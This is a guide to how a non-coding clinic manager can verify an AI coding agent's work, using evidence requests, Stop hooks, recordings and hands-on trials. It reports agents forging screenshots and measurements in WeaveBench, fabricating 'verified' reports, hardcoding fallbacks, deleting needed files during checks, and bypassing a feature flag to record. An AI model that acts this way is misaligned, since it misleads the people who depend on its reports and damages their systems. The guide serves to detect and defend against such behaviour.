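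> Build online booking for our clinic. Patients choose a doctor and a time, enter their name and email address, and can log in later to see their appointments. Our receptionist will prepare each day from the appointment list, so if a booking is missing, nobody will expect that patient. Work only in the preview, with invented patients. After your last change to the code, check three claims. The first is that bookings are saved. Book an appointment through the page as a patient would, then query the appointments table and show me the new row. This check fails if there is no new row, or if the doctor, date or time differs from what you booked. The second is that confirmation emails are sent. Book an appointment using my email address, then tell me which mail service sent the message and when. This check fails if the service is a mock, or if nothing reaches my inbox within ten minutes. The third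 is that patients cannot see each other's records. Create patients A and B, log in as B and open the web address of A's appointment. Show me the whole screen, including the address, then log out and try again. This check fails if any of A's details appear either time. For each claim, write "passed", "failed" or "not checked", and include the steps you took, the full output, the time and the commit identifier. "Not checked" is an acceptable answer, but if something stopped you from running a check, tell me what it was. Tell me about any mock data or services the app still uses. Do not change a check to make it pass, and do not delete or reset anything to run one. I will make some bookings of my own before I accept the work, and after we publish, I will ask for the same checks on the public app.

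The email to the manager's own inbox is an independent record. The commit identifier and the time let her match the evidence to the current version. She has also made clear that everything so far concerns the preview. Asking for the full output guards against the kind of filtering that produced "All clean". The sentence about the receptionist is there because Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explaining a request's purpose as well as its content, so that the model doesn't have to guess.

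Some changes need less checking than this. Yang and colleagues recommend matching the depth of checking to the decision that depends on it. When the agent changes the clinic's opening hours, the manager can just look at the page.

### Ways to enforce the request

An agent may ignore a request for evidence or forget it during a long session. There are four common ways to keep the agent following the request, and they differ in how reliable they are and how much setup they need. The details below are for Claude Code.

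| Method | When it applies | Can a non-coder set it up? |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | To the current piece of work | Yes, by typing it |
| A standing instruction file | From the start of every conversation | Yes, in plain language |
| A skill | When the agent finds it relevant or the user calls it by name | Yes, by installing one or answering questions |
| A Stop hook | Every time the agent tries to finish | With the agent's help, though she can't judge the script by reading it |

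**A sentence in the prompt** works on any task and in any product with a chat window, but the builder has to remember to include it every time.

A standing instruction file can save the manager from repeating the parts of her request that never change, such as the three permitted answers and the commit identifier. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, so she could put those parts there and include only the claims themselves in each new request. Anthropic describes these instructions as advisory and warns that the agent may ignore rules in a file that is too long. It suggests cutting any line whose removal would not cause mistakes.

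A **skill** is a set of written instructions for one kind of task. A published skill called "verification before completion" tells the agent to work out which command would prove a claim, run it in full, read all the output and check it against the claim before making the claim. Neither an earlier run nor another agent's word counts. When the agent writes a test for a repaired fault, it must also take the repair out, show that the test now fails, put the repair back and show that the test passes. Taking the repair out makes the claim temporarily false, so the agent can see whether the test result would look the same if the claim were false.

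The manager could also have a skill of her own. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) recommends first trying the built-in /verify skill, which starts the app and observes the changes. If that isn't enough, users can describe the check in plain English, as they would to a new colleague, or have a tool called skill-creator interview them about it. Anthropic also warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work, so stricter wording doesn't always help. A skill is still only text that the model reads, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a checklist may direct an inspection but "cannot satisfy itself".

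**A Stop hook** does not depend on the model's cooperation in the same way. A hook is a command that the software around the model runs automatically at a set point, and a Stop hook runs each time the agent finishes responding. It can run the project's tests and, if they fail, send the agent back to work. There are limits to this:

- After eight blocks in a row, Claude Code overrides the hook and lets the agent finish. The end of a session is therefore no proof that the check passed.
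- A hook blocks the agent only if its script reports the failure in a form that Claude Code recognizes as a block. If the script crashes with some other error code, Claude Code shows an error notice and the agent can finish.
- The hook can only be as good as the check it runs. If the agent wrote tests that always pass, the hook will let everything through.

According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, users can edit a settings file or describe the hook they want and have Claude write it. The /hooks menu then shows whether the hook exists. If the agent wrote the script, the manager should also see it work once. She can ask for a test that is certain to fail, tell the agent to finish, and see whether the hook sends the agent back to work.

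A Stop hook can also ask a second model a plain-language question, such as whether all the requested tasks are complete. This needs no script, but the second model decides from the information the hook passes to it and doesn't open the app. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, hooks also run in the desktop app and in cloud sessions, but a cloud session doesn't read the personal settings file on the user's own computer. A hook the manager keeps there won't run when she works in the cloud, so she should ask the agent to save it with the project.

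The detailed request and a short instruction file are enough for the clinic to start with. A hook is worth adding once the project has tests that somebody has good reason to trust.

### Do required checks improve the work?

The best-known figure comes from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. Trivedy (2026) reports in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* that the score of LangChain's coding agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The underlying model stayed the same. In the most common failure, the agent had written a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain added instructions to plan, build, test and fix, and a checklist that intercepted the agent before it finished and reminded it to compare its work with the task.

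However, LangChain changed several other things at once. It also gave the agent a description of its folders and tools, warnings about the time left, and a prompt to reconsider when it kept editing the same file, and it adjusted how much the model reasoned at each stage. The reasoning setting alone made a large difference. With maximum reasoning throughout, the agent kept running out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% one level lower. The 13.7-point rise therefore can't be credited to the checklist alone. LangChain also found the agent's weaknesses by studying its runs on this kind of task, so the gain may be smaller on other work.

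In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by testing one design at a time. They ran seven models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software projects. One design told the agent to run what it had built, inspect the output and fix any defects. Others stopped the agent when it tried to finish and sent it back to check.

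| What the researchers added | Change on Terminal-Bench | Change on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 points | +3.9 points |
| The same instruction in the user's message | +1.2 points | −1.1 points |
| A stop before finishing (eight designs) | +0.7 to +6.0 points | −0.5 to +6.2 points |

The system prompt is the text a product gives the model before the conversation begins. The instruction had almost no average effect in user messages, which are what a builder normally types. The designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish gave some of the larger gains, but cost roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as much to run. Having a separate model review the work did better for less money.

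The extra checking also caused some failures that the averages don't show. In one task, an agent with the instruction deleted a code repository to prepare for another test and removed a part that the task needed. It failed, although the same model had passed without the instruction. That is why the sample request includes a line about not deleting anything to run a check. The researchers also had people compare games, data explorers and other visual projects, which are closer to a booking page. The instruction did not help with these, and the judges slightly preferred the work done without it.

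These stops only told the agent to look again. A Stop hook that runs a test and blocks the agent from finishing if the test fails is stronger. *Mingbird* (2026), which describes software for running small models as agents, reports a test of whether the software's automatic completion checks could be replaced by one sentence telling the agent to reread the task and verify every required item. Over 18 tasks, the sentence did not noticeably narrow the gap between Mingbird and three rival systems that received it, though a small benefit could have gone unnoticed with so few tasks.

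### Do they make reports more honest?

LangChain and Zhang et al. counted solved tasks but did not measure whether the agents' reports were true. An agent's work can improve without its reports becoming more honest. In OverclaimBench, for example, delegation improved coverage but not honesty. An agent can also report honestly on poor work, for instance by writing "not checked" against two of three claims.

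The most favorable evidence on honesty comes from Anthropic, which recommends telling Claude Fable 5 to check each claim against a result from the current session before reporting progress, and to state explicitly what is "not yet verified". In Anthropic's own testing, this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic gives no figures, and its statement covers only one family of models. It also covers only fabricated reports, so the instruction might not stop an agent from leaving out the files it skipped. Still, the result is consistent with the finding by Guo and colleagues that explicit instructions made hidden failures less common but didn't eliminate them.

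*Trilemma* (2026) found no such benefit in a different setting. Its agents represented employees in a simulated office and had instructions to keep the real reason for a request confidential. When the researchers added a sentence asking for honesty, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without the sentence, and 38 misdirected their colleagues, compared with 34. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

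The contrast probably arises because these agents had to balance the request for honesty against an order to conceal something. An agent with nothing to hide can easily follow such a request. The clinic's manager is unlikely to order concealment, but she could create a milder conflict by adding that the system has to be finished tonight and that she doesn't want to hear about problems. *Trilemma* did not test deadlines, so the size of that effect is unknown, but she loses nothing by leaving the sentence out.

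## Screenshots and screen recordings

The clinic's manager can look at a picture of the booking page without reading code, and several products now attach pictures to finished work. In the invented example above, a screenshot raised her confidence that a feature works from 63% to only 73%, because many broken features look fine in a still image. A recording can show her more, depending on what the agent recorded and where.

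### How an agent makes a picture

To photograph the clinic's app, an agent usually takes these steps:

1. It starts the app on its own machine, at an address such as 127.0.0.1. That number always means "this same computer", so nobody else can open the page.
2. It opens a browser through a control program such as Playwright, a free tool from Microsoft. The browser is often headless, meaning that it runs without a visible window.
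3. It sends commands to open a page, click a button or fill in a box.
4. The control program saves the page as an image, or records a video while the commands run.
5. The agent attaches the file to its report.

The last step does not prove that the image file came from the browser. An agent can just as easily make one with a drawing program, and the manager would receive it in the same way.

Google built these steps into Antigravity, a programming tool it launched in November 2025. Google (2025) uses the word "Artifacts" for the screenshots and browser recordings that Antigravity's agents produce, as well as for task lists and plans. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the builder gets a plan before the coding starts and a walkthrough at the end. A plan records only what the agent intends to do, and a walkthrough is largely a longer version of the agent's own report,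 so the screenshots and recordings are the part worth checking. Antigravity can also generate images of a design before the page exists, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk about the product, so the manager should ask whether an image is a screenshot or a mock-up.

Cursor followed in February 2026, when its *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* announced that finished work would come with videos, screenshots and logs. Each cloud agent has a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop, where it can run the app, use a mouse and keyboard, and record the result. The builder can also take control of that desktop and try the app there, according to Cursor's *Capabilities*.

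Smaller tools add recording to agents that lack it. ProofShot records video and collects errors while the agent clicks through the app, then puts everything into one file that opens in a browser. Its maker, jberthom, stresses in *Show HN* that the agent does not decide whether the app passes. With shot-scraper video, the agent writes a script that lists every click and pause, and the tool runs the script and records it. In *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video*, Willison (2026) describes the tool as his latest attempt to get agents to demonstrate their work. His earlier tool, Showboat, has the agent build a written demonstration.

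### The case for pictures

Google's slogan for Antigravity was "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". Google argued that scrolling through an agent's raw commands is tedious, whereas a builder can check a screenshot at a glance and leave comments for the agent to act on. The argument is even stronger for the clinic's manager than for a programmer, because she couldn't understand the commands even if she read them all.

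Screenshots and recordings also help when there are too many changes to try by hand. Nelle and Robbins report in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that more than 30% of Cursor's own accepted code changes came from cloud agents. A video lets a colleague judge such a change without installing it. Forestwalk's *Coding Agents Gotta Attach Demo Videos* recommends videos for small fixes, where opening a private copy of the app each time would slow the team down, but says people should still try larger changes themselves. It prefers video to screenshots because a screenshot can't show flickering, needless animation or a confusing sequence of screens.

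A picture can show faults that an automatic test misses. A commenter on ProofShot's announcement pointed out that a test of a drawing program can confirm that a file contains a circle when the user can't see it, because the circle is transparent or its layer is hidden. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026) comes with a small practice app that has a similar fault. The correct note is already in storage, so a check of the data would pass, but an orange panel covers the Submit button so nobody can press it. The app also includes checks at phone width. The clinic's manager should ask for a picture at that width too, since a button that fits on her computer may be covered on a patient's phone.

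Taking a screenshot can also improve the work, because the agent may notice the fault itself. Another commenter told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that a chat window was scrolling off the screen. Codex said it had fixed this, agreed with the user that the fix had not worked, and tried again without success. It found the problem only after the user told it to look at the page in a headless browser. This is one anecdote, and in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, telling agents to run and inspect their work did not improve their results on visual projects.

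### How a true picture misleads

Replit uses the term "Potemkin interfaces" for pages that look finished but have nothing connected behind them. In the clinic's app, the calendar might offer the same free times every day because the agent typed them into the page, and the "Book" button might do nothing. A screenshot can't show that the button is dead, but a recording can if the agent presses it. Even then, the app may respond with a false message. One faulty version of the practice app in *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* displays "Saved N001" after storing a different note, N002.

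Demonstrations also tend to use invented data and substitute parts, often for good reasons. Replit's testing agent enters mock data "when necessary". For the shot-scraper video, Willison told the agent to film a demonstration database it had created, at an address only his own computer could open. The agent's script also replaced the browser's clipboard, which holds copied text, with a stand-in that kept the text in memory, so the word "Copied" in the video doesn't show that copying works in an ordinary browser. A programmer can spot the substitution in the script, which Willison published, but it isn't visible in the video.

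A screenshot may show a page that the agent built only to photograph. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Claude Fable 5 why a text box had an unwanted scrollbar. He came back to find the agent opening browser windows on his computer. It had written a separate test page with four versions of the box and taken a screenshot of it in Safari. It had also edited the app's own templates so that a dialog opened by itself. The agent was trying to find a bug, not deceive anyone, but its screenshot shows a convincing text box, with the app's usual prompt inside, on a page that no user will ever visit. The full screenshot reveals this because the four versions are numbered and labeled, and the page's address begins with "file:", which means it is a file on Willison's computer. Cropping the screenshot to a single box would have removed those clues. In the clinic's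 app, a crop could also leave out an error message at the bottom of the page.

In an example from Cursor's launch post, the company asked an agent to add links to the pages of its plugin marketplace, and the agent filmed itself clicking each one. The marketplace was behind a feature flag, a switch in the code that hides a feature from users. According to Nelle and Robbins, the agent bypassed the flag for local testing and restored it before delivering the work. It also merged its changes with the latest version of the main code and resolved the conflicts.

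This was sensible, and Cursor was open about it, but the app in a recording like this differs slightly from the one the builder receives. A user who followed the same steps in the delivered app might not reach the page until somebody turned the flag on. The problem is more serious for the clinic, where an agent might switch off the login check to take a screenshot of a patient's page. If the check stays off, anyone can open the page. Even if the agent switches it back on, the recording doesn't show whether patients can log in. The manager should therefore ask what the agent switched off or replaced in order to record.

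A screenshot doesn't normally show which version of the app it came from, and an old one can mislead the agent too. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on desktop work, describes a run in which GPT-5.4 corrected a document and then checked it in a word processor window that still displayed the earlier text. The agent concluded that its correction had failed, repeated the work, and overwrote the correct file with an out-of-date one. The preview causes similar confusion because it can look exactly like the public app and differ only in its address.

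A recording follows one route through the app, and the agent usually chooses it. The agent can also rehearse, discard the takes that go wrong and deliver the one that works. ProofShot trims its videos, but awkward stretches can be informative. For example, jberthom mentions recordings in which the agent needed three attempts to work a toggle button. In another of Cursor's examples, an agent chose a better route after changing a label that reports errors in a file. It tested a file with several errors and a file with none, so it saw both things the label could display. For the clinic, the equivalent is to book an available appointment and then try to book one that is already taken.

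### Forged screenshots

The best evidence that agents deliberately fake screenshots also comes from WeaveBench. Li and colleagues set 114 tasks on a real Linux desktop, many of which required screenshots as proof of the work. The instructions forbade agents to draw fake screenshots and listed the permitted ways of taking real ones. An agent that couldn't take a screenshot could leave a note explaining why and lose only the points for that screenshot. An AI model then judged the files and the transcripts, and people checked a sample of its verdicts.

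Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 together failed 1,735 of 2,209 runs. Li and colleagues attribute 17.6% of these failures to pictures that the agent drew instead of capturing. That is about 305 runs, or 14% of all runs.

In one task, GPT-5.5 had to build a dashboard with three panels and take a screenshot of each. It took a screenshot of the first, then cropped parts of that image and labeled them as the other two. In a task on circuit boards, it needed views from two angles and submitted the same image twice under different names. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't start an astronomy program, so it drew the pictures with charting software and reasoned that this was acceptable.

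About 70% of the cheating cases, which included invented measurements as well as fake pictures, happened when the tools were working, so broken tools don't explain most of them. Cheating also made up a larger share of stronger models' failures, while weaker models more often submitted nothing. Newer models have since replaced all three models, and these tasks were much harder than taking a screenshot of a booking page.

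Well-documented cases of forged screenshots in real projects are very hard to find. The closest is *Antigravity bug*, a complaint from a user who saw a list of seven changed files and clicked "Accept all". The agent reported that it had implemented and verified the feature, but according to the user, nothing had been saved to disk. This is one person's account, and it concerns a list of changes rather than a screenshot. Forgery may be rare in ordinary work because an agent can usually take a real screenshot of a web page, but people who accept a forged one may also never find out.

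WeaveBench gives a rough idea of how much a builder misses by looking at "artifacts, not logs". A judge that saw only the finished files passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of the tasks, but one that also examined the transcripts and gave no credit for forged work passed it on 33.3%. The manager can't examine a transcript this way, so she needs a recording whose content would be hard to prepare in advance.

### When the recording is missing or broken

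A more ordinary problem, reported by users of Cursor's cloud agents, is that the recording never arrives. Mikil_Foss, in *Getting Video Demos out of Cloud Agents*, reported that agents mostly attached broken video files and often claimed not to have the recording tools. Cursor's staff replied that this looked like "a known class of bug". In *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, one user waited about 20 minutes for an upload that did not finish, and another found no way to view a recording that the agent had described as complete. In *Cloud agents demo recordings aren't working*, an agent refused to record, and staff suggested switching models. Complaints continued into mid-October 2026, when a Cursor forum thread titled "Agent screen captures are not in sync" was active.

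These faults make a missing screenshot weaker evidence that the feature is broken. In the earlier example, a missing screenshot lowered the chance that the feature works from 63% to about 18%, assuming a working feature almost always produces one. If the recording tool instead fails 40% of the time, whether or not the app works, a missing screenshot lowers the chance only to about 53%.

If a recording is missing or won't play, the manager should treat the claim as unchecked. This doesn't prove that the agent is hiding something, but she still needs other evidence, and a written assurance that the recording went well doesn't count. She should also be careful about accepting the agent's explanation for missing evidence. In the circuit board task, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced all 11 screenshots with notes that no display was available, although Claude Opus 4.7 had taken 16 screenshots in the same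 task.

### A recording to ask for

Once the clinic's app is public, a single recording can close most of these gaps. The manager first picks an invented patient and an appointment time that the clinic can spare. This is a challenge input, so the agent can't have prepared for it. She also has to permit the booking explicitly, because it changes live data. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* points out that permission to inspect a public page is not permission to alter its records. Her request might read:

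> Record one uncut video of our published app in an ordinary browser window, with the address bar visible the whole time. Start at our public web address. Book Dr. Lindqvist for next Thursday at 11:20 under the name Petra Quillfeather, using my email address. When the thank-you page appears, log in as Petra, open her appointments and reload the page. Then log out and try to book the same doctor and time for a second patient, Otto Quillfeather. The check fails if Petra's appointment is missing after the reload, if any detail is different, or if the app accepts Otto's booking. You may create Petra's appointment and the logins you need, but change nothing else in the public app. Tell me which commit is published, and whether you switched off, bypassed or replaced anything in order to record. If you can't make the recording, write "not checked" and tell me why. Do not send another picture in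 its place.

Showing the address bar may be a problem, because a headless browser doesn't have one. Cursor's cloud agents can record an ordinary browser window on their own desktop instead. The invented names matter for privacy as well as testing. If the builder lets Cursor post pictures to GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, the links are hard to guess, but anyone who has one can open the picture without logging in.

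When the video arrives, the manager should compare the address it shows with the one the clinic gives patients, and the name, doctor and time with the ones she chose. Each part of the request guards against a particular fault but leaves something unchecked.

| Part of the recording | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public address in view | Filming the preview or a test page | An imitation page with a drawn address bar |
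| No cuts | Removing a failed step, or joining two versions of the app | Earlier takes that the agent threw away |
| The manager's own patient and time | Mock data and old recordings | Other doctors, dates and kinds of appointment |
| Page reload | A confirmation that exists only on the open page | Data that only this browser holds, or that disappears when the server restarts |
| Refused second booking | Showing only the route that succeeds | Two patients who book the same time at the same moment |

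Data that survives a page reload may still not be saved permanently. In the practice app, the note survives a reload, but the server keeps it only in temporary memory, so a restart would erase it. If the receptionist can see Petra's appointment on her own computer, the data are not confined to the agent's browser, and an imitation page is very unlikely. She would still have to check again after a server restart to know that the appointment lasts.

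The video doesn't settle the other two claims, about confirmation emails and access to other patients' records, so those need separate checks. It also shows only the version that was public when the agent recorded it, so the manager needs a new recording with a different patient and time when she next publishes a change to the booking page.

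## Using the app yourself

The clinic's manager can use a recording to check only what she thought of when she asked for it. When she uses the app herself, she can follow up anything that looks odd, go back a page or press a button the agent never mentioned. A live demonstration is a trial of the running app in front of the person who decides whether to accept it. Its three forms differ in who chooses the input and who operates the app.

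| Form | Who chooses the inputs | Who operates the app | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drives and the manager watches | The agent | The agent | The agent may follow a route it knows will work |
| The manager dictates each step | The manager | The agent | The agent may repair or work around faults between steps |
| The manager uses the app alone | The manager | The manager | She may not think of trying the thing that fails |

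**When the agent operates the app**, it opens a browser on the manager's screen, or on a remote desktop she can watch, and books an appointment. It can't cut out a failed step as it could in a recording, though it can rehearse beforehand. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* recommends that a person choose the task and decide the expected result before the agent starts. The manager will probably have to take over at some login pages. In that article, the agent stopped and asked for help when it reached a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) or a request for a second login code.

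Watching an app is also a poor way to get to know it. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) describes a system in which app owners try each version before release, and cites a navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris. In that experiment, operators who had been less involved in the controls understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do after a failure. The experiment did not involve coding agents, but a manager who has only watched bookings may likewise be slow to notice a missing step.

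The manager can dictate each step, such as "choose Dr. Lindqvist" and then "take 11:20 on Thursday", while the agent clicks. This is useful if the preview runs on a machine that only the agent can reach. But if a button does nothing, the agent may fix the code and press it again, so that she sees only a successful booking. She should tell it to stop at the first failure and change nothing until she has seen the problem.

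The user can test the app on her own device, without the agent taking part. This is the strongest form of this check, provided she tries more than the most obvious path through the app.

Choosing the inputs matters more than watching live. Suppose the booking page works only for one name and time that the agent wrote into the code. If the agent books with that name and time, the manager sees a success, whether she watches live or plays a video the next day. If she chooses the name and time herself, the page fails, and a video would show that too. Watching live protects her against a doctored video, but doctored videos have not turned up in real projects, while hardcoded results and mock data have turned up repeatedly.

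### Choosing a challenge input

Challenge inputs can be names, dates or amounts, as long as the agent doesn't learn of them until the work is finished. They are especially good at exposing hardcoded results.

DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) records what went wrong when the Columbia University research group built more than 15 apps with five coding tools. One was a journal app with a button that was supposed to summarize the user's entry with an AI service. The agent had used a placeholder key instead of asking for the real one, so the request failed and the app displayed a hardcoded reply that began "Today was a good day". A tester who had typed a cheerful entry might have accepted that as a summary, but an entry about a burst pipe would have made the failure obvious.

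A silent fallback occurs when an app fails to get real data and displays something else without an error message. *The Claude Code Problem No One Warns You About* describes one developer's account of an app that seemed to work for three days before the developer discovered that its data wasn't real. It recommends testing against something that only real data could match, such as a value the builder doesn't control or a count that should change.

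The clinic could do this if its app reads free appointment times from the calendar the receptionist already uses. The manager asks the receptionist to block one free time, then reloads the booking page. If the page still offers that time, the app is either not reading the calendar or reading it too slowly to prevent a double booking.

Ordinary values make poor tests. Sample data often include a Smith with a ten o'clock appointment, so seeing one in the app proves little. The manager also needs to know the right answer in advance, especially when the app calculates something. DAPLab describes a shop that should take 10% off any order over $40, and an agent that instead takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. A single $50 item comes to $45 under both rules, but two $30 items should come to $54 and the faulty shop would charge $60. Anyone who knows the discount rule can work out that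 the two $30 items are the better test.

Finally, the manager has to check the value somewhere other than the page where they typed it. Even a thank-you page with the patient's name on it may only repeat the text from the form.

### When the app mishandles the value later

A challenge input tests the app only as far as the manager follows it. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three coding systems build four apps each and compared every version with expectations they had written in advance. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and from every system. In the image galleries, all three systems saved a user's favorites by position instead of by image, so after a reload the favorites referred to different images. In the clinic, the equivalent would be an appointment that looks right when the patient books it but appears under someone else's name the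 next morning.

Later requests can also break something that has already passed a test. Vir and colleagues asked for a speaker schedule in which each speaker could occupy only one slot. When a later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped the original rule, so testing that rule before the change would not have revealed the failure.

Some faults appear only when an app holds at least two records, so a trial with one record, however unusual, will miss them. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading app that Weber built with an AI assistant, without writing any code by hand. Edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred automatic tests had passed despite this fault, and a person found it while using the app.

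The manager should therefore make at least two bookings and check the first again after making the second. She should also follow a booking through the receptionist's list, any change of time and any reminder, until the clinic no longer needs it. If the app sends reminders the day before an appointment, she has to wait for one.

### A routine for the clinic's app

Before she starts, the manager writes down the name, doctor and time she will use and what she expects to see at each step. She picks a time the clinic can spare and warns the receptionist.

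1. **Open the public address in a private window.** She types the address that patients will use instead of following a link from the agent. A private window opens without her usual logins and stored data. This rules out a test of the preview by mistake, and a page that works only because she is already logged in as the builder.
2. **Book with an unusual name**, such as Ottilie D'Arcy-Møller, and her own email address. If the confirmation shows a different name or time, the app may be using hardcoded or sample values. The apostrophe, hyphen and "ø" also test whether the app can handle names that real patients have. If the booking fails, she can try a plainer but still unlikely name to see whether those characters were the cause.
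3. **Reload the page.** She logs in as Ottilie, opens the appointment and reloads. This rules out a booking that exists only on the open page. In a speaker scheduler that Vir and colleagues built with Lovable, an app-building service, neither the speakers nor the schedule survived a reload.
4. **Look again from a second device.** A phone on mobile data is a good choice. This rules out a booking that only the original browser holds, and an app that patients can't reach from outside the clinic's network. It doesn't show where the app keeps the booking, which takes a look at the database.
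5. **Cancel on the phone, then check on the computer.** The appointment should be gone and the time should be free again. This rules out a button that only hides the appointment on one screen, and a cancellation that leaves the time blocked.
6. **Enter something invalid.** She tries a date in the past, an empty email field and a time that another patient has already booked, one at a time. The app should refuse each one and explain why. This rules out a form that accepts whatever a patient types.

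In the last step, she should try every way the app lets her enter a value. Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, tested an app for managing school trips. Its pop-up calendar refused birth dates before 2013, but the app accepted any typed date, including one in the future. They reported this along with many other faults, and the agent replied that every correction was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". When they typed a future birth date again, the app still stored it and gave the pupil's age as 0. The next version refused such dates.

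If any step fails, the manager can send the work back and report which step failed, what she typed and what she saw. Even if all six pass, she still doesn't know whether one patient can open another's records, because testing that requires two patient accounts.

### How many tries are enough

The routine catches faults that occur every time. Other faults come and go, perhaps because two patients click at once or an outside service responds slowly. Suppose a fault ruins a share *p* of all bookings at random. One booking then works with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* bookings in a row all work with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* tries is therefore:

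1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a fault that strikes 10% of bookings, ten tries give 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

| Number of tries | Chance of seeing a 10% fault | Chance of seeing a 1% fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 29 | 95% | 25% |
| 299 | almost 100% | 95% |

The manager can use the same formula to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after a run of clean tries. If 10% of bookings failed, thirty in a row would all work only about 4% of the time. So after thirty clean bookings, the manager can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%. A shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of clean tries, which gives 10% for thirty tries and 1% for three hundred.

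A failure rate below 10% can still be too high. If the clinic takes forty online bookings a week and the app loses one in twenty, about two patients a week will arrive without an appointment. At that rate, you would have a 21% chance of seeing no failures in thirty test bookings.

These figures hold only if the tries resemble real use. Many faults occur only under particular conditions. In one of the shops that Vir and colleagues tested, a discount code failed when the cart contained limited-edition items, so no number of orders for ordinary items would have revealed the fault. Or suppose the clinic's app fails on an older type of phone that 10% of patients use. One booking from that type of phone would reveal the fault, but thirty from the office computer would not.

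The manager should therefore vary the doctor, day, type of appointment and device roughly as her patients do. If half of them book on a phone, she should make half of her tries on one. She should leave out the routine's invalid entries when she counts the thirty tries. Those entries are good at finding faults, but few patients will try to book a date in the past, so she can't learn much from them about how often an ordinary booking fails.

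The count also applies to only one version of the app. In AppLooper, the app stays unchanged while the owner inspects it, the owner's approval covers that version, and any later change needs a new approval. If the manager's seventeenth booking fails and the agent fixes the fault, she can't add the next thirteen successes to the first sixteen. She should repeat all thirty bookings after a change to the booking code, but she doesn't need to after a change to the opening hours.

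### How people test apps when they don't read the code

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by instructing AI, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-written code, including that it can look correct and hide problems. Their behaviour differed more. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never did were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a fault because they couldn't understand the code. In all three groups, the typical respondent agreed with the statement "I usually run the code once to see if it works."

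If a fault appears in 10% of runs, running the app once has a 10% chance of revealing it. The survey probably doesn't capture everything non-developers do. It asked about checking code, so someone who tried every button but read no code might truthfully have answered "never". The answers are also self-reports, and fewer than a third of the non-developers had built web or mobile apps. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people coded without AI, those who did more of it checked more often, and being a professional made no clear difference by itself.

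Geng, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, watched what people did instead of asking them. They gave 19 programming students an hour to build a budget app in Replit. The students spent most of their effort trying the app out, and the researchers counted 1,164 such actions:

| Action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a typical use | 1,067 | 91.67% |
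| Reloading the app | 71 | 6.10% |
| Trying an unusual or invalid input | 26 | 2.23% |

Nine of the 19 students never tried an unusual input, such as a negative amount or an empty field. When students reloaded the app, it was usually to get past a technical hitch, not to test whether the data survived. Geng and colleagues note that many students were still struggling with basic faults when the hour ended, so they might have tested more widely with a working app. But all the students had studied some programming. A clinic manager with no such training may be even less likely to type a negative number on purpose, which is a good reason for her to follow a written routine.

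Knowing the clinic may help the manager more than knowing code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate how well each user understood the task. Users rated as novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs did almost as well as those in them (29% versus 34%). Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but notices when a script mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. The manager has the same kind of advantage if she knows, say, that new patients need a double appointment.

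Part of this result may be circular. The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify, and success could be based on the user's own confirmation. People who checked more could therefore have scored higher on both expertise and success. That would still favor checking, but it makes the effect of expertise itself harder to judge.

For many apps, a person's own trial may be the only test. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) found automatic tests in 52.8% of 335 public, self-described vibe-coded projects, compared with around 90% of popular projects. The share among vibe-coded projects is rising, and reached 72.2% in late 2026. But apps with tests still need a personal trial. In the exam-grading app, four features passed every automatic test and then failed in use. In one case, the browser blocked a document preview and showed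 a security error instead, which nobody could see without opening a real browser.

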